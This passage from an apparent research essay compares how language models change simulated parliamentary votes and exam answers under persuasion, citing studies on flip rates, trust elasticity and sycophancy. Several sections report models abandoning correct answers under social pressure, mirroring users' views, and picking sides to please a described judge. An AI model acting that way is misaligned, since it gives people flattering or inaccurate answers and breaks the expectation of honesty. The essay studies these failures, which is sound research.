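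| Reason for the change | What happens in the repair debate | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an argument | The objection about small firms outweighs the law's benefits | Use a weaker objection to the same provision. Fewer votes should change. |
| Using the speeches as evidence about the proposal | The model infers that the law is badly designed | Add an official summary of the law to both prompts. Fewer votes should change. |
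| Following the prevailing tone | Most speakers sound worried, so the model votes AGAINST | Keep the worried tone but remove the reasons. About as many votes should change. |
| Failing to hold the persona | The model loses track of what an EPP member would want | Add the party's past votes to the persona. Fewer votes should change. |

None of these tests is conclusive on its own. A record of past votes could help a model stay in character, but it could also supply better grounds for rejecting an objection. Accepting an argument also overlaps with learning about the proposal, because "this law will burden small firms" is both a reason to oppose the law and a claim about its effects. Kreutner and colleagues attribute the frequent changes in ECR and ID to the model failing to stay in character, but they ran none of the tests in the table.

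### When tone and repetition are enough

Models can change their answers without receiving a better reason. *SWAY* (2026) measures how much more a model agrees with a position when a question's wording nudges it towards that position than when the wording nudges it away. A score of zero means the wording has no effect. On open debate questions, Llama averaged 0.64 and Gemma 0.66. Claude Haiku averaged −0.06, meaning it leaned slightly against the nudge.

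Repeating evidence can also change a model's answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its yes-or-no answer in 67.6% of cases when it received several distinct pieces of evidence, and in 76.5% when it received paraphrases of a single document. The model seems to have treated the paraphrases as separate evidence.

One model wrote all the critical speeches in the replay, often by rewriting similar praise as similar caution. Several of the speeches could therefore have the same effect as one objection repeated, even though the prompt attributes them to different speakers.

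### How often models abandon a correct answer

*Who Flips?*, published in June 2026, tests persuasion more directly. The researchers took 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, and ran a test in two stages:

1. They instructed a model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong answer.
2. In a fresh session, they asked the question normally. If the model answered correctly, they showed it the argument, with a note that this reasoning "supports another choice as correct", and asked again.

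The main measure is the answer flip rate:

flip rate = challenges that end in a wrong answer ÷ all challenges to correct answers

The basic prompt did not identify the argument's author. Another version told the model that it had produced the reasoning itself in an earlier session. The table shows the flip rates in percent.

| Model | Anonymous argument, all lengths | One sentence | Ten sentences | Attributed to the model itself |
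|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 36.3 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 20.3 |

Longer arguments made little difference on average. They clearly raised the flip rate only for the two smaller Qwen models, and the small declines for the three steadiest models could be due to chance. The shorter speeches in the European Parliament replay may therefore have affected some models and not others.

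Attributing the argument to the model raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B's rate could rise very little because it was already near the maximum. The effect was much weaker than in the simulated debate about South Korea's reactors, where the same kind of label swayed most agents.

The researchers also challenged each model with ten-sentence arguments written by the other six. Which model was challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, which model wrote the argument for 12.0%, and the subject for 9.3%. A replay that uses only Llama personas is therefore weak evidence of how other models would vote, even if the speeches are carefully written.

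The model that writes the arguments still matters, though. When the researchers used the argument that had flipped the most models on each question, Llama-3.3-70B's flip rate rose from 79.3% to 94.1%. Some of that increase is expected, because they chose arguments that had already worked. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of the selected arguments, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote only 8.8%. If the Llama model that wrote the reversed parliamentary speeches is similarly unconvincing, a more persuasive model might have changed more votes.

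### Why the same family looks steadier in the replay

Llama-3.1-8B, which Kreutner and colleagues call Llama3-8B, gave up nearly every correct exam answer, but without a persona it changed its vote on at most ten of the 47 proposals in the replay. Their Llama3-70B, an earlier release than the one in *Who Flips?*, changed its vote on at most 19. The larger model had the bigger net shift in the replay, even though the smaller one was easier to move on the exam.

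The subject matter can't explain the gap, because models should change their answers more readily on political questions than on exam questions. Within MMLU, the average flip rate was 80.8% for moral disputes and 20.9% for elementary mathematics. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), in which models tried to persuade one another, also found them easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones.

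The format is a more likely cause. In *Who Flips?*, the model has already answered when the next message supports a different option. That message can work as an instruction to reconsider, whatever its argument. In a replay, the model has no earlier answer to revise, and about a third of the speeches still support the proposal.

Other experiments suggest that this difference is large. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models often gave in to a counterargument during a conversation even when they could identify the right answer when shown both arguments side by side. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 13 models mirrored the user's view at a median rate of 50.0% when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% when the user argued for a position. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely resisted.

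The Qwen models show the contrast best. Their default votes did not change in the replay, but in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B changed about 70% of its initial answers and Qwen2.5-7B about 69% over several turns of persuasive conversation.

Llama-3.1-8B may also change its answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked models for their position on controversial claims before and after an exchange, then again after eight unrelated questions. Without any persuasion tactic, Llama-3.1-8B changed its position and kept the new one in 86.7% of trials. With tactics such as appeals to evidence or authority, it did so in only 65.8% to 80.6% of trials. The model's positions are therefore unstable in conversation, and its 97.3% flip rate probably includes many changes caused by that instability.

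A single experiment could connect the two designs. Researchers would take the 47 proposals and show the model the reversed speeches either in a fresh prompt or after it has already voted. In each case, they would use both the mixed debate and a debate with only critical speeches. Comparing the results would show whether the extra vote changes come mostly from the conversation, which gives the model an earlier vote to revise, or from the balance of the debate, which shifts when the favourable speeches are removed.

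### Scaling a change by the strength of the persuasion

A flip rate counts a change of position prompted by a rumour the same as one prompted by a clinical trial. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) propose a measure, trust elasticity, that accounts for this difference. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own position, and the researchers attached a source and a study to it.

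The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (1) to the World Health Organization (4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (1) to a large randomised trial (4). The formula is:

trust elasticity = points moved towards the opposing claim ÷ (authority × evidence)

A two-point move scores 2 if a Reddit user cites a pilot study, but only 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125 if the WHO cites a randomised trial. A negative score means the model moved further from the opposing claim.

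All four models barely moved on clearly false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. Average scores on these claims ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. On reasonable claims worded in absolute terms, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day has no more benefit than walking 7,500, they ranged from 0.14 for Qwen to 0.73 for Llama. When a Reddit user cited a 24-person pilot study about stretching before exercise, Llama moved six points, the full length of the scale.

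GPT-4o often responded to the source's prestige rather than to the evidence. Qi and Lerman compared low-authority and high-authority sources when the evidence was weak. On 10 of the 12 claims, the more prestigious source moved GPT-4o further in at least three quarters of these comparisons.

The average score mostly reflects how a model treats poor sources. If a model moved the same distance every time, the weakest of the 16 combinations would supply nearly a quarter of its total score. A model with a low score could therefore be ignoring good evidence as well as poor evidence. The formula also gives a Reddit user with a randomised trial the same strength as the WHO with a pilot study, which is debatable. Since each model wrote its own opposing claims, some models may have faced better claims than others.

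Researchers can't calculate trust elasticity for the replay because the speeches have no named source and nobody graded their evidence. They could add both, for instance by attributing the forecast of higher repair prices to either an anonymous blog or the Commission's impact assessment.

### Changing a position without changing behaviour

A simulated vote is a statement, and a model's statements do not always predict what it does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both statements and behaviour. The researchers asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate a model from another developer, then asked again. To measure behaviour, they gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism.

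After the debates, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions but only 40.6% of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its actions. GPT-5 therefore looks more than twice as persuadable as Claude by stated positions, but about equally persuadable by actions. Geng and colleagues did not subtract the changes that repeating the questions alone would cause, so some of these shifts may be noise.

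The researchers also had models read long political texts, which is closer to reading a debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, mostly in the direction of the text. To test whether specific information caused these changes, the researchers took three conservative texts and ten political topics, and hid the sentences most relevant to each topic. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of these cases, both with the full text and with 200 relevant sentences hidden.

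Geng and colleagues conclude that general framing matters more than specific information. That fits a model following the prevailing tone, but the test is not conclusive because the texts could run to 80,000 words, and the remaining sentences may have contained plenty of indirect argument.

Jeong and colleagues found an even weaker connection when the later task was unrelated to the persuasion. Agents spent 56% longer on web research after a persuasive exchange than after a neutral one. But they did so whether or not they had changed their stated position, and agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes in behaviour. To learn whether an AI agent would act differently after a debate, researchers need to give it a task and observe what it does.

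### Choosing a side to suit the audience

A model may also change its position because of who is listening. Carro and colleagues first recorded the usual positions of four models on 145 subjective questions. They then told each model to persuade a judge whose described views conflicted with its usual position, and let it choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

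The models switched sides far more often with these judges than when the prompt did not describe the judge. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) both in debates against another model and in conversations with the judge alone. They switched before anyone had presented an argument. The models had been told to win, so they switched as a tactic, not because their beliefs had changed. A similar line in a replay, such as a reminder that the party leader will check the vote, could also change votes.

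The actual judge of these debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was much steadier. When different models debated the same question, it picked the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior views influenced many of the verdicts. Its task was fairly similar to a default model's in the replay, since it had no persona, read arguments for both sides and chose a position.

### Good and bad reasons to change

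A model is useless for studying debate if it never changes its votes or changes them after every speech. It should respond to good reasons and resist bad ones. *MillStone* (2025), which tested nine models on 107 contentious issues, treats a change of position as a sign of open-mindedness, following John Stuart Mill's defence of listening to opposing views. *Who Flips?* treats one as a failure. Both can be right, because *Who Flips?* only presents arguments for wrong answers. It does not test whether a good argument would correct a mistake, so a model could get a low flip rate by resisting every argument, good or bad.

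In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours. When a model answered a factual question correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with relevant evidence. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after evidence | Corrected it when the user presented the evidence as a personal view |
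|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure alone than to correct a wrong one when given a good reason. Qwen3-8B corrected its mistakes nearly as often as Llama did but gave in to pressure about a quarter as often. A single rate that combined both kinds of change would make Llama look more responsive, even though most of the difference comes from Llama giving up right answers under pressure.

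Training a model to change its answers less often can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, it gave up correct answers 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones about 50 points less often. Training it both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones reduced this trade-off but didn't remove it.

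*Challenging the Evaluator* also separates how often a model changes its answer from how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When users simply asked DeepSeek-V3 whether it was sure, it switched to the alternative in 27.0% of cases where its original answer was right and 60.1% where it was wrong, a difference of 33 points. When users disagreed in a confident, casual way, it switched much more often, in 69.5% and 97.2% of cases, but the difference shrank to 28 points.

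Even for newer models, a single rate of change is still an unreliable measure of how persuadable a model is. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent models on moral questions and compared each reply with one from an otherwise identical conversation without the user's objection. A user who confidently stated the opposite view raised GPT-5-mini's rate of change by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that stated no view raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7. The models' ranking under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other.

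### Which claims a vote-change rate can support

If researchers repeat the runs and also test rewritten speeches that keep their original stance, they can use the vote-change rate to measure how strongly a model's votes depend on the stance of a particular set of speeches. They can also compare how often different models or groups of personas change their votes under the same conditions. This is useful to anyone building a simulated parliament, since a simulation whose results depend on who wrote the speeches needs careful handling.

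To tell whether a model is gullible, open-minded or good at weighing arguments, researchers need to vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their stance, number, length and tone the same. The overall rate of vote changes isn't enough. Suppose two models both change 20% of their votes on average. One changes 30% after strong objections and 10% after weak ones, while the other changes 20% after either. Only the first model's votes depend on the quality of the objections.

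*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) varied the strength of arguments for and against political claims, and stronger arguments shifted models' positions further. Strong arguments are hard to identify in a parliamentary replay because most proposals have no correct vote. Researchers can check some objections against the text of the law, but forecasts are a matter of judgement, so several experts would have to rate them without knowing how the models voted.

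The number of votes an argument changes can't replace ratings of its quality. In Carro and colleagues' debates, models won more often when they defended their usual positions, yet GPT-5 rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant.

Each persona needs a second rating for how much an argument should matter to its party. If the complaint that the AI Act is too lenient changed the votes of Green personas but not of personas who dislike regulation, the personas would be responding to reasons in character, even if the Greens changed their votes often.
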